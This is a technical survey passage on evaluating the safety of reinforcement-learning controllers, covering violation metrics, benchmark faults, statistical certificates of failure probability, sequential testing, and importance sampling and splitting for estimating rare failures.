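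Kushwaha and Biron tested PPO with and without the filter on holding the quadrotor steady in three dimensions, and the two measures gave opposite rankings. With the filter, the policies broke some limit on more steps (16.2%, compared with 12.4% without it) but broke a limit that the filter protected in fewer episodes (6.0%, compared with 10.4%).

### Violations during training

Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final policy's reward, its cost and the *cost rate*, which is the average cost per step over all of training. They argue that the cost rate should include everything the robot did while learning, not just separate test runs. The cost rate distinguishes two algorithms that end with equally safe policies after very different numbers of accidents.

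CRAX has a measure called cumulative violation, which counts only costs above the budget. If C(t) is the mean episodic cost at time t in training and d is the budget, then

cumulative violation = average over training of max(C(t) − d, 0)/d

A value of 0.5 means that the average excess was half the budget. A value of zero means that the mean cost never exceeded the budget, but violations may still have occurred. For example, if every training episode has 1,000 steps and 20 violations, each with a cost of 1, and the budget is 25, the cumulative violation is zero. A training run of 500 million steps would still contain 10 million violating steps, which is a cost rate of 0.02.

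Tomilin and colleagues compared how quickly four algorithms learned on the easiest level of all eight tasks. They measured learning speed by the area under the reward curve, scaled so that an algorithm scores close to 1 if it reaches the best final reward early. P3O, which strengthens its penalty on cost when the policy violates the constraint, learned fastest on average. It scored 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for PPO-PID, a version of PPO-Lagrangian designed to reduce swings in the penalty.

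P3O also had the highest cumulative violation during training on every task where any of the four exceeded the budget, except the circling task. On the humanoid speed-limit task, its average excess during training was larger than the budget itself. Its final policies on that task had a mean cost of 19.3, so they appear safe in a table of final results.

PPO-PID learned almost as fast on average as PPO-Lagrangian and had a lower cumulative violation on every task where either exceeded the budget, so the comparison does not show that fast learning requires more violations. Slow learning can make an algorithm look safe. FOCOPS stayed within the budget throughout training on the humanoid speed-limit task, but it barely learned to move forward.

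### Faults in safe-control-gym

Kushwaha and Biron found two faults in safe-control-gym's quadrotor tasks when they audited an earlier version of their own study. One was that the software silently replaced the user's chosen range of start states with its default. As a result, about a third of the two-dimensional episodes and two thirds of the three-dimensional ones began with the drone already outside its angle limit.

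Such an episode counts as a failure at step 0, whatever the policy does. Even a perfect policy would therefore have a failure probability of about 0.33 or 0.67, so no correct certificate could guarantee p ≤ 0.01. The share of violating steps would still vary between policies, but much of the difference would reflect how quickly each returned the drone to a permitted angle.

The other fault was in the default path for the three-dimensional tracking task, a figure of eight that exceeded the drone's speed limit on 41% of its steps. On those steps, a policy could obey the limit only by leaving the path and losing reward.

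Such a conflict can be a useful test if users know about it. Yuan and colleagues include a tracking task they openly call "impossible", with limits narrower than the path, to show how different controllers compromise. With the default figure of eight, a user could mistake violations caused by the path for a weakness of the policy.

Kushwaha and Biron restored the chosen start ranges and drew every start from the middle half of each permitted interval. They scaled the path by 0.7 to keep it within the speed limit, corrected their learning algorithm and repeated every experiment. The new results are more informative about the policies, but they apply to drones that start well inside the limits, so a policy that did well could still fail often from starts near the edge.

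The corrected study did not support five claims from the earlier versions:

- The filter reduced violations in quadrotor tracking by 96.8%. This figure came from tests with both faults. In the corrected three-dimensional task, SAC with the filter broke some limit on 12.6% of steps, compared with 12.2% for SAC without it.
- There were no constraint violations on the cart-pole tasks. In the corrected evaluation, the earlier PPO-based method violated constraints on about 14% of steps. The redesigned methods had no violations of the limits that their filters protected.
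- The filter provided formal safety at every step without reducing performance. In fact, its guarantee holds only if the model's error stays within a safety margin and the filter can find an action that meets all its conditions. On the running tasks, a margin large enough to certify the policies cost most of the reward.
- The size of the margin predicted how well the filter would work. With a fixed margin, the share of steps on which it covered the model's error ranged from 0.3% to 95%, depending on the policy.
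- Several theorems guaranteed safety over a finite horizon. They assumed that the data used to set the margin were statistically interchangeable with data from the deployed policy. This was false because the data came from a different policy.

Kushwaha and Biron attribute only the 96.8% figure directly to the two benchmark faults. The audit did not examine other studies, which may have the same problem if they used the affected start settings or the default path. Researchers can find both faults before training a policy by checking the start states and the path against the limits.

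## Estimating failure probability from independent rollouts

A benchmark test in which k of n episodes fail can also provide a certificate, as long as the policy was fixed and the episodes were independent. Computer scientists call this *statistical model checking*, in which a program simulates a system many times and infers the probability of an event from the results. The calculation covers one policy and one planned test, and is invalid if researchers pick the policy or the stopping point after seeing the results.

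### The exact binomial bound

If each rollout fails with probability q, the probability of at most k failures in n rollouts is

B(k; n, q) = Σ C(n, j) qʲ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed over j = 0 to k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose which j rollouts fail. This probability falls as q rises. The *Clopper–Pearson bound*, named after two statisticians, is the largest q for which it is still at least β. For the drone with 3 failures in 1,000 rollouts, which earlier earned a certificate for ε = 0.01, the bound at β = 0.05 is about 0.0077.

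The bound is wrong only if it falls below the true p. That requires a k so low that B(k; n, p) is less than β, and the chance of getting such a low k is less than β. The certificate p ≤ bound is therefore correct with confidence at least 1 − β, for every n and p.

With no failures, B(0; n, q) is simply (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this equal to β gives the bound p ≤ 1 − β^(1/n). To certify a risk level ε with a clean record, the tester needs

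n ≥ ln β / ln(1 − ε)

At 95% confidence this is close to 3/ε.

Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound:

p ≤ k/n + √( ln(1/β) / (2n) )

Hoeffding's inequality applies to the average of any quantity with known limits, including rewards and costs with such limits. It is very loose for rare failures because it allows for as much random variation as if half the rollouts failed. The table gives the number of rollouts needed at 95% confidence.

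| Risk level ε | Exact bound, no failures | Exact bound, one failure | Hoeffding, no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 600 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | About 1.5 million |
| One in a million | About 3 million | About 4.7 million | About 1.5 trillion |

The difference between Hoeffding's inequality and the exact method is smaller when p may be anywhere between 0 and 1. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) calculates that estimating a probability to within ±0.01 at 95% confidence requires 18,445 runs with Hoeffding's inequality and at most 9,701 with the exact method.

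The confidence interval in most textbooks, which treats the estimated failure rate as normally distributed, is misleading when no failures are observed because its width is then zero. A drone with a failure probability of 0.01 per rollout gets through 50 rollouts without a failure 61% of the time, and the interval would then put its failure probability at exactly 0.

Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9999% increases the number of clean rollouts needed for a 1% risk level only from 299 to 1,375. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, used this higher confidence for a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a band of heights. A million rollouts gave an upper bound of 0.0143, while the true value, estimated from 100 million rollouts, was about 0.0137. Lowering the risk level ε requires many more rollouts,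 because the number needed grows in proportion to 1/ε. At one minute per flight, the three million test flights needed for a one-in-a-million risk level at 95% confidence would take nearly six years of continuous flying, so researchers use importance sampling and other methods for rare failures.

A good drone can also fail the test. If the tester runs just enough rollouts to certify ε when none fail, a drone whose p is half of ε passes only about 22% of the time, and one whose p is a tenth of ε passes about 74% of the time. Good policies pass more often if the test is longer and allows some failures. At a 5% risk level and 95% confidence, Kushwaha and Biron accept up to 1 unsafe episode in 100, 4 in 200 or 8 in 300. A policy with p = 0.025 would pass the 300-episode test about two thirds of the time, compared with 22% for a test that requires 59 rollouts without a failure.

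### Ten thousand simulations without a collision

*Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving* (Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues, 2019) shows how a clean test record can differ from a guarantee based on a model. In the study, a simulated car learned to turn left at a junction without traffic lights, with another car, a pedestrian or both in the way. Before training, dynamic programming on a grid of positions and speeds gave the highest achievable probability of completing the turn without a collision for each state and action. The car could then choose only actions for which this probability was above 0.9999. If there were none, it had to take a fallback action such as braking hard.

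With its actions restricted, the trained policy had no collisions in 10,000 simulations. Policies trained by ordinary RL, with a penalty for collisions, had collisions in 0.2% to 0.96% of runs, depending on the traffic. This is strong evidence that the restriction made the car safer.

But the clean record alone bounds p only at about 3 in 10,000, which is too loose to confirm a success probability of 0.9999, or at most 1 failure in 10,000. Confirming that by testing alone would take 29,956 clean runs. Bouton and colleagues acknowledged that more simulations might produce collisions, but they believed the requirement was strict enough to prevent them in their simulator.

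The model-based figure also has limitations. The threshold applies to one action followed by the safest possible driving, but the trained policy may choose another slightly risky action at the next step. If every action carries a collision risk of just under 0.0001, the risks add up to about 0.2% over the 22 steps of an average turn past one other car. Interpolating between the grid points, which are 2 metres apart, adds further error. Bouton and colleagues note that a stricter threshold could compensate for this, but they do not calculate how strict it should be. The bound of 3 in 10,000 from the simulations is therefore better supported, at least for traffic that behaves as it does in the simulator.

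### One policy or a training method

RL papers usually report tests of several policies trained with the same algorithm but different random seeds. Kushwaha and Biron, for example, trained five policies per method and ran each for 50 episodes under normal conditions. If all 250 episodes ended without a failure, the average failure probability of the five policies would be at most 1.2%, at 95% confidence. This bound holds even if the policies have different failure probabilities, because for a given average, 250 episodes without a failure are most likely when the probabilities are equal.

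For any one policy, the bound is weaker, at 5.8%, because only 50 of the episodes tested it. The two figures are consistent, since one policy could fail in 5.8% of its episodes while the other four never fail, for an average of about 1.2%. The 5.8% bound is the relevant one for someone who plans to install one of these policies on a drone.

Neither figure applies to a sixth policy from the same algorithm. Suppose that some training runs produce a policy that always fails, and the rest produce one that never does. Five good policies in a row show, with 95% confidence, only that at most about 45% of runs are bad, because 0.55⁵ is about 0.05. More episodes per policy would not lower this bound. To show with the same confidence that at most 5% of runs are bad, the researchers would need 59 seeds without a bad one.

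In one experiment, Kushwaha and Biron changed how a cart-pole learner evaluated its actions. One of the five training runs stalled, and its policy violated a protected constraint in 92% of episodes. The average over the five policies was 18%, which was not close to any single policy's rate, so the table also lists the worst seed. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* likewise reports both the pooled share of safe episodes and the worst seed's share. It tested each of ten policies on 1,000 episodes, so a policy with no unsafe episodes has an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure probability.

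Comparing two algorithms on a few seeds is unreliable for the same reason. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) compares a standard safe-RL method with a version that also uses a vision-language model. With three seeds at each of two training lengths and 200 test episodes per policy, the new version had violations in 19.8% of episodes and the standard one in 20.8%. But the new version had a lower average cost in only four of the six matched pairs, and the paper reports no detectable improvement. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a 2021 analysis of Atari games found that comparing average scores from five runs could make a meaningless change look like an improvement more than half the time.

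### Choosing the best of several controllers

The exact bound also fails if a tester tries several controllers and reports only the best result. For example, a tester might run 59 rollouts on each of 20 controllers whose failure probabilities are all just above 5%. Each controller has about a 5% chance of no failures, so if the tests are independent, there is about a 64% chance that at least one finishes without a failure. If the tester picks that controller, they would certify it at a supposed 95% confidence even though it is unsafe.

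The tester needs no correction if they make a claim only when every controller has a clean record. If even one controller had p above 5%, the probability of all the records being clean would be below 5%. The error arises when the tester can choose a controller that passed by luck.

The simplest remedy is to choose a controller on one set of rollouts and test it on another. *Risk-Constrained MPPI Tuning with Update-Aware MA-ES Racing* (2026) describes this procedure for a predictive controller with many settings. The designers re-evaluate a shortlist on separate development scenarios, select one controller and freeze all its settings. They then test it on unused scenarios, whose number they fixed in advance. The guarantee holds however they selected the controller, but not if they respond to a failed test by adjusting the controller and retesting until a version passes.

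The tester can instead divide the allowed error probability β among the m controllers, as DARSY does among its intervals. The *Bonferroni correction* allows each test an error probability of β/m, so the chance that at least one certificate is wrong is at most β. The *Šidák correction* allows slightly more, 1 − (1 − β)^(1/m), but requires independent tests. Vincent and colleagues point out that running every controller on the same random seeds makes the tests dependent, so the tester must then use Bonferroni.

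For 20 controllers, either correction raises the number of clean rollouts needed for a 5% risk level from 59 to 117 per controller, or 2,340 in all. Screening each controller on 20 rollouts and testing the best on 59 fresh ones takes 459. But if that controller fails, the tester has no certificate, while dividing the allowance certifies every controller that passes. With either correction, the number of rollouts per controller grows slowly, reaching 194 for 1,000 controllers. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) applies the Šidák correction while a vehicle is driving. Each time the vehicle replans, its computer simulates many candidate policies and divides the allowance for that round among them.

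**Fixed-sequence testing.** Kushwaha and Biron test candidates in a fixed order so that they don't have to divide the allowance β among them. The candidates share one policy but differ in the margin their safety filter keeps from the limits, which ranges from eight times the original margin down to zero. Before collecting any test data, they fix the order, the risk level, the confidence and the number of episodes. They then test each candidate on fresh episodes with the full β, stop at the first one that fails the test, and certify the last one that passed.

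Call a candidate unsafe if its failure probability is above ε. If no candidate is unsafe, no certificate can be wrong. Otherwise, consider the earliest unsafe candidate. The procedure must pass this candidate before it can certify it or any later one. Its episodes are fresh, so the chance of passing it is at most β, whatever happened in earlier tests. The chance of certifying any unsafe candidate is therefore also at most β.

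However, one early failure ends the sequence. On the cart-pole tasks, the largest margin was so strict that the filter could not satisfy all its conditions at once. Every policy failed that first test, so the smaller margins went untested. Kushwaha and Biron then chose a second order, starting with a smaller margin, and ran it on fresh episodes. Because they chose it after seeing the first order fail, the chance of a false certificate across both stages is up to 2β, or 10% instead of 5%.

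### Stopping a test early

Testers often want to check results as they arrive and stop once the results are good enough. With an ordinary bound, this is another form of picking a lucky result. Suppose a tester plans to certify p ≤ 5% after 59 rollouts without a failure. If one fails, the tester continues to 93 rollouts and accepts one failure, then if necessary to 124 and accepts two, then to 153 and accepts three. Each rule by itself would pass a drone with p just above 5% at most 5% of the time, but a tester who applies all four in turn would pass it about 11% of the time.

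Recalculating a standard interval as samples arrive makes it more likely to exclude the true probability at some point. Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* that this is certain to happen if a tester recalculates after every sample for long enough. They found this mistake in most earlier work on learning a Markov decision process from samples, where a program collects data until its interval is narrow enough. Budde and colleagues found similar problems in general-purpose tools. Five of the eight tools that could analyze a fixed number of runs used a valid method by default, compared with only two of the ten that could stop sampling automatically.

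One solution is to plan the looks at the data in advance and divide β among them. With four looks, each gets 0.0125, and a record without failures must contain 86 rollouts instead of 59.

Another is a test that remains valid however often the tester looks. The tester starts with a score of 1 and updates it after each rollout:

- After a safe rollout, multiply the score by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.042.
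- After a failure, multiply it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.

Each factor is the probability of that outcome if p were 1%, divided by its probability if p were 5%. If p is 5%, the expected factor is 0.95 × (0.99/0.95) + 0.05 × (0.01/0.05) = 1, and if p is higher, it is below 1. An unsafe drone's score is therefore a supermartingale, like the money of the gambler described earlier. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The tester can check the score after every rollout and certify p ≤ 5% as soon as it reaches 20.

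| Failures so far | Rollouts needed in a test of fixed length | Rollouts needed in the sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |
| 3 | 153 | 193 |

With a fixed length, the tester must choose one row before starting. The sequential test lets the tester continue after a failure, with each failure adding 40 rollouts. If no failures occur, it needs only 14 more rollouts than the fixed-length test that allows no failures.

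This example uses the same ratio as the *sequential probability ratio test*, which Budde and colleagues describe as an efficient way to check a probability against a threshold. Kueffner and colleagues replace the fixed guess of 1% with a prediction from the samples so far. They test every possible value of the probability at once, and the values not yet rejected form a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that, with the stated confidence, all contain the true probability. Their complete method needed on average about a fiftieth of the samples of the previous best method, partly because it chose better where to sample.

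A score of this kind is also called an *e-value*. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) uses such tests while a controller is running. New tests start at regular intervals so that certificates can reflect recent observations, and each test gets a smaller share of the allowance than the one before. The first gets about 49%, the second 13% and the third 6%. The shares never add up to more than 100%, however long the system runs.

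Early stopping matters most on physical robots, where every trial takes time and supervision. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) develops sequential tests for comparing robot policies. These tests need fewer trials because they can use more detailed measures than success or failure. *AnyRank* (2026) ranks several policies. It first divides the allowed error probability among the comparisons, then shifts it between them as the test proceeds, which is more efficient than a plain Bonferroni correction.

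### Rollouts that are not independent

All these methods count rollouts, and dependent rollouts contain less information than the same number of independent ones. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) sets out what independence requires when a buyer tests a policy whose workings the vendor keeps secret. Each episode must have a newly drawn start state and new sensor and actuator noise. The simulator must also reset fully, so that nothing carries over between episodes.

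Suppose a tester runs 1,000 episodes of a navigation task but uses only 20 room layouts, 50 times each. If the layout alone decides whether the robot hits something, the test contains only 20 independent results. A test with no collisions then gives an upper bound of 14% on p, rather than the 0.3% that 1,000 independent episodes would give. This is a realistic risk in benchmark suites where most of the randomness comes from the layout. Cutting one long flight into 1,000 pieces causes a similar problem, because a gust at the end of one piece continues into the next.

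The definition of failure must also match the claim. GS and colleagues count an episode as a failure if the policy misses its goal or if its total cost exceeds a budget. Counting missed goals prevents a policy from looking safe by ending every episode immediately. But a bound on the probability of this kind of failure also bounds p only if the budget is zero and every violation has a cost.

### Failures between time steps

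A simulator computes the state at discrete times, and a test usually checks only at those times whether the state is in the safe set. A drone could dip below its minimum height and recover between two checks. The failure probability p is defined only over steps 0 to H and does not include such dips, so a certificate can be correct for the simulated steps but too optimistic about the physical flight.

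The effect can be large when the state is close to a limit. Suppose a drone is 5 cm above its minimum height at two successive checks, and random movement between checks has a standard deviation of 10 cm. If its height follows Brownian motion, the standard model of continuous random movement, the chance that it dropped below the minimum between the checks is 61%. A real drone has inertia and moves more smoothly, which reduces the risk. More rollouts do not help, because they all miss crossings that happen between checks.

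Modali and Tanaka (2026), in *Higher-Order Approximation of Exit Functionals in Sampling-Based Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, tested a controller on a simulated wheeled robot in a narrow passage. The controller estimated the probability of leaving the safe set from simulated paths and adjusted itself to keep that probability at 10%. With the standard simulation method, which uses equal time steps, the robot left the safe set in 13.4% of 1,000 test episodes. With a more accurate method that takes much smaller steps near the boundary, it left in 10.5%. For a second model of the robot, the rates were 13.0% and 10.0%. If the true probability were 10%, chance alone would rarely produce rates as high as 13.4% and 13.0%.

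In theory, the standard method's error in estimating when a path leaves the safe set shrinks with the square root of the step size, so cutting it tenfold takes steps 100 times smaller, while the more accurate method's error shrinks almost in proportion to the nominal step size. Modali and Tanaka's measurements on the first model were close to both predictions. A tester without a more accurate method can repeat part of the test with much smaller steps. If the share of failed episodes clearly rises, the original steps were too coarse.

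## Estimating the probability of rare failures

Counting failures in ordinary rollouts becomes impractical when failures are very rare, even for a rough estimate. The relative error of the estimate k/n, meaning its standard deviation as a fraction of p, is

relative error = √((1 − p)/(np)) ≈ 1/√(np)

A system that fails with probability p in each rollout is expected to fail np times in n rollouts. Estimating p with a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, and reducing the error to 1% takes about 10,000. For a drone that fails once in a million episodes, this requires about 100 million rollouts for 10% error and 10 billion for 1%.

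Importance sampling and splitting can need far fewer runs. Importance sampling changes the distribution of the gusts to make failures more common, then corrects the estimate for that change. Splitting keeps the original distribution and copies the runs that come close to failure.

### Finding a failure and estimating its probability

No correction is necessary if the tester only wants to find a failure. *Falsification* searches for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail, while *adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely one.

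These searches can find failures when ordinary testing finds none. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports such a result for a commercial self-driving truck system, using adaptive stress testing and a second method, diffusion-based failure sampling. The paper also checks the failures for shared patterns of sensor noise, which can help engineers diagnose the cause. But a collection of failures does not show how often the truck would fail on the road.

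Even the probability of the most likely failure is a poor guide to p. Suppose each gust independently has one of ten equally likely strengths. Every sequence of 200 gusts then has a probability of 10⁻²⁰⁰, so the most likely failing sequence has that probability whether the drone fails in one episode in a million or in half of them. Here p depends on how many sequences cause a failure, and a search for one of them does not count the rest. A search that finds no failure does not bound p either, because its runs are not sampled from the distribution that defines p.

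### Importance sampling

Let τ be a complete run, P(τ) its probability under the original distribution, and c(τ) equal to 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. The tester draws runs from another distribution Q, called the *proposal*, under which failures are more common. Multiplying and dividing by Q(τ) gives

p = Σ P(τ) c(τ) = Σ Q(τ) × [P(τ)/Q(τ)] × c(τ)

The last expression is an average over runs drawn from Q. The tester can therefore estimate p by giving each run the weight W(τ) = P(τ)/Q(τ), also called its likelihood ratio:

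estimate of p = (1/n) Σ W(τᵢ) c(τᵢ)

This estimate equals p on average for any number of runs, provided that Q gives some probability to every failing run that is possible under P.

Suppose a severe gust hits the drone in one episode in 1,000 and makes it fail one time in ten, and nothing else makes it fail. Then the failure probability p is 0.0001, and 1,000 ordinary rollouts would probably contain no failures. The tester instead simulates a severe gust in half the rollouts. Gust rollouts are now 500 times too common, so each gets a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 50 of 1,000 rollouts fail, so the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0001. Its relative error is about 14%. Ordinary sampling would need about 530,000 rollouts to match that.

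The ideal proposal draws only failing runs, in proportion to their original probabilities:

Q*(τ) = P(τ) c(τ)/p

Every run then has a weight of exactly p, so a single run gives the right answer. Nobody can use this proposal directly because its formula contains the unknown p, but practical methods can try to approximate it.

### The cross-entropy method

*The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation*, by Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, describes a way to approximate the ideal proposal, Q*. The user chooses a family of distributions with adjustable parameters, and the method searches for the member closest to Q*. Closeness is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For many common families, the new mean of each random quantity is simply its weighted average over the failing runs.

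The difficulty is that the initial sample may contain no failing runs to average. The method therefore approaches failure in stages:

1. Draw runs from the original distribution and select the 10% that came closest to failure.
2. Fit a proposal to those runs, using their weights.
3. Draw new runs from that proposal and again select the worst 10%, which will usually be closer to failure than before.
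4. Repeat until the selected runs all fail, then draw a larger sample from the final proposal to estimate p.

Kroese and colleagues apply this to a project with ten activities, some of which must finish before others can start. Each activity takes a random time with a mean of 1, and a failure is a project that takes longer than 20. In the initial sample, the slowest tenth of projects took more than 7.05, which became the first threshold. The next three thresholds were 11.09, 14.69 and 17.87, and the fifth stage reached 20. The final proposal made some activities about four times as long as usual but hardly changed one that seldom affects the total.

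A million runs sampled from the proposal distribution fitted by the cross-entropy method gave an estimated failure probability of 1.72 in a million, with a relative error of 2%. A million ordinary runs typically gave an estimate of 3 in a million, with a relative error of 60%. The cross-entropy method used about a thousandth of the runs that ordinary sampling would need for the same precision, including the 500,000 runs used to fit the proposal.

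### Weights over long episodes

The project has only ten random quantities, but a 200-step drone episode has at least 200. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, derive the weight for such an episode. The dynamics and the policy are the same under both distributions, so their probabilities cancel. What remains is one ratio per step for the disturbance wₜ in state xₜ:

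W(τ) = product over all steps of P(wₜ | xₜ)/Q(wₜ | xₜ)

Suppose the gusts are independent and Gaussian, and the proposal shifts the mean of every gust by 0.22 standard deviations. Under the proposal, each ratio has an average of 1 and an average square of 1.05. Because the ratios are independent, their averages multiply, and so do the averages of their squares. After 200 steps, the average weight is still 1, but the average squared weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. Half of the episodes have weights below 0.008, and a few with very large weights bring the average up to 1.

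The *effective sample size*, (ΣW)²/ΣW², is the number of equally weighted episodes that would be about as informative as the weighted sample. Here it is roughly n/17,000, so 100,000 episodes give an effective sample size of about six.

Whether this ruins an estimate of p depends on what causes the failures, because only the weights of failing runs enter the estimate. The table shows the results of using the same shifted proposal for two imaginary drones with the same p.

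| The drone fails when | p | Rollouts needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|
| The sum of all 200 gusts is more than 3 standard deviations above its mean | 0.00135 | About 1/220 as many as ordinary sampling |
| The last gust alone is more than 3 standard deviations above its mean | 0.00135 | About 8,000 times as many as ordinary sampling |

If the sum causes the failure, every shift contributes to it, and no failing run has a weight above about 0.011. If only the last gust matters, the other 199 shifts only add random variation to the weights. A proposal that helps with one kind of failure can therefore be far worse than using no proposal for another.

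Delecki and colleagues address this with a proposal distribution that depends on the current state, so it can change the disturbances where they matter most. A neural network sets the mean and spread of each disturbance. Training also gives some credit to near-failures, because otherwise the network would learn nothing from most early runs. The table gives the average absolute error over ten trials of 50,000 runs each. The cross-entropy version uses one distribution of disturbances for all states.

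| System | Steps | p | Ordinary sampling | Cross-entropy | State-dependent proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | 0.000020 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 100 | 0.000059 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 40 | 0.000022 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 200 | 0.000066 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

On the longest task, the cross-entropy method was less accurate than ordinary sampling. The state-dependent proposal learned to distort the F-16's measured roll angle just before the aircraft would pull up, which delayed the manoeuvre. This proposal's advantage is large, but the smallest errors in the table are uncertain because the reference values for p are themselves estimates from 10 million ordinary runs. For the pendulum, those runs produced only about 200 failures, so the reference value has a relative error of about 7%.

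### Failure regions that are never sampled

The pendulum can fall to the left or to the right, but the cross-entropy proposal pushed it in only one direction, and its estimates were on average 54% too low. The spread over the ten trials was just 5 percentage points, so comparing the trials would not have revealed the error.

A small spread does not show that the estimate is accurate, because the tester computes the spread only from the failures in the sample. The proposal gave falls in the other direction some probability, so in theory the estimate was still correct on average. But the missing half would have come from extremely rare runs with very large weights, and ten trials were evidently too few to include them.

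*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which estimates rare failures in language model outputs, calls this problem "under-coverage". According to the paper, an estimate can collapse even when the proposal produces more failures than ordinary sampling. Finding many failures is therefore not evidence that the proposal covers all the important ones.

A common safeguard is a *defensive mixture*. The tester draws a share α of the runs from a distribution S that seeks failures and the rest from the original distribution:

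Q = αS + (1 − α)P

Q is always at least (1 − α)P, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With an even mixture, this limit is 2.

This cap limits how much one run can change the estimate, but it does not direct more runs to the region that S misses. Suppose a tester uses an even mixture of the original distribution and S for the pendulum, and S again ignores falls to one side. Of 50,000 runs, about 25,000 come from the original distribution, and each has about a one in 100,000 chance of falling to the neglected side. There is a 78% chance that no such fall occurs, and the estimate is then about 0.00001, half the true value. If one occurs, its weight of 2 adds 0.00004, and the estimate becomes two and a half times the true value. Almost every test of this size therefore gives a wrong estimate, even though the estimates are correct on average.

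Falsification, which searches for failures, can help build the proposal distribution. Delecki and colleagues note that such searches tend to settle on a single failure, so the tester would have to search for several different kinds and build a proposal that covers all of them. Even then, there may be other kinds of failure that no search found.

### From an estimate to a certificate

Dietrich and colleagues use a defensive mixture to certify a set of start states. In their formulation, the tester samples only the start state, so each importance weight is a single ratio and does not degenerate over the episode.

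The algorithm first uses a Gaussian process to predict which start states lead to failure. It mostly simulates start states near the boundary of the predicted failure region, with occasional random ones elsewhere. It then encloses that region in a simple flat-sided shape and draws start states uniformly from the shape.

The exact binomial bound does not apply to the weighted results, because they can take values other than 0 and 1. Dietrich and colleagues instead use an *empirical Bernstein* bound, which depends on the measured variance V of W(τ)c(τ). If M = 1/(1 − α) is the largest possible weight, then with confidence 1 − β

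p ≤ estimate + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7M ln(2/β)/(3(n − 1))

Their proof ends with this formula. The theorem as displayed mistakenly puts the last term under the square root.

In a car-following experiment, Dietrich and colleagues took the set of start states that would be safe if the following car could brake at 8 m/s², then ran simulations from that set with braking limited to 3 m/s². The cars collided from 0.845% of the starts, all in a small region near the edge of the set. The gap between the importance-sampling bound and the true p shrank almost in proportion to 1/n, compared with about 1/√n for the binomial bound.

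That faster rate eventually ends because any defensive mixture produces both safe and failed runs, so V stays above zero and the square-root term comes to dominate. With an even mixture, β = 0.05 and a perfectly learned region, the square-root term would dominate after about 570,000 runs.

The second experiment uses the quadrotor for which a million ordinary rollouts gave a bound of 0.0143. A million rollouts from a mixture with α = 0.15 gave a bound of 0.0138, closer to the true value of about 0.0137. The learned region missed some failures. Dietrich and colleagues chose the small α as a compromise, since a larger one helps only when the region is accurate.

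These gains come from systems that fail in about 1% of runs. For rarer failures, the last term of the bound becomes a serious limitation because it remains even if the estimate and V are both zero. With 10,000 runs, β = 0.05 and an even mixture, it is

7 × 2 × ln(40)/(3 × 9,999) ≈ 0.0017

The certified bound on the failure probability therefore cannot go below 0.0017, however good the proposal distribution is. With 10,000 ordinary runs and no failures, the bound would be 0.0003. A tester could even discard the failure-seeking half of the mixture and get a bound of about 0.0006 by applying the binomial bound to the other 5,000 or so runs, provided none of them failed. The tester would have to choose this analysis before seeing the results.

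More runs lower the limit but do not remove the disadvantage. For the same number of runs, the last term alone is larger than the binomial bound for zero observed failures, for any α and β.

With a perfectly learned region and the same settings, importance sampling gives the better certificate once there are enough runs for ordinary sampling to find about 100 failures. At the car's p of 0.00845, the Bernstein bound for importance sampling would typically be 0.0020 above p after 10,000 runs, compared with 0.0017 for ordinary sampling's binomial bound. After 100,000 runs, the margins would be 0.0002 and 0.0005. When p is very small, importance sampling can therefore greatly improve the estimate without improving the certificate.

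### Splitting

Splitting divides the path to failure into levels, each closer to failure than the one before. An episode must pass through every level to fail, so p is a product:

p = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2, given level 1) × … × P(fail, given the last level before failure)

Suppose the drone normally flies at 4 metres and fails below 1 metre. The tester sets levels at 3.5, 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 metres. If the drone has a 0.1 chance of sinking from its normal height to the first level before the episode ends, and the same chance of sinking from each level to the next, the probability of failure is p = 0.1⁶ = 10⁻⁶.

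The tester starts 1,000 runs, of which about 100 sink to 3.5 metres. The simulator makes ten copies of each of those 100 runs and continues them from the moment the original reached that height, with new random gusts. About 100 of the 1,000 copies reach 3 metres, and the tester repeats the process in half-metre steps down to 1 metre. The estimated probability that a run sinks to 1 metre is the product of the six observed shares.

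This takes 6,000 runs, most of them only parts of an episode. If the stages were independent, the relative error would be

√(6 × 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000)) ≈ 23%

Ordinary sampling would need about 18.5 million episodes to match this. The real error is likely larger, because copies of the same run share a history.

Splitting needs no weights, since every run follows the original distribution. But it requires a simulator that can save a run and restart it from the middle, with new randomness after each copy. If chance affects only the start state or the layout of a room, as it largely does in many RL benchmarks, all the copies of a run will end the same way.

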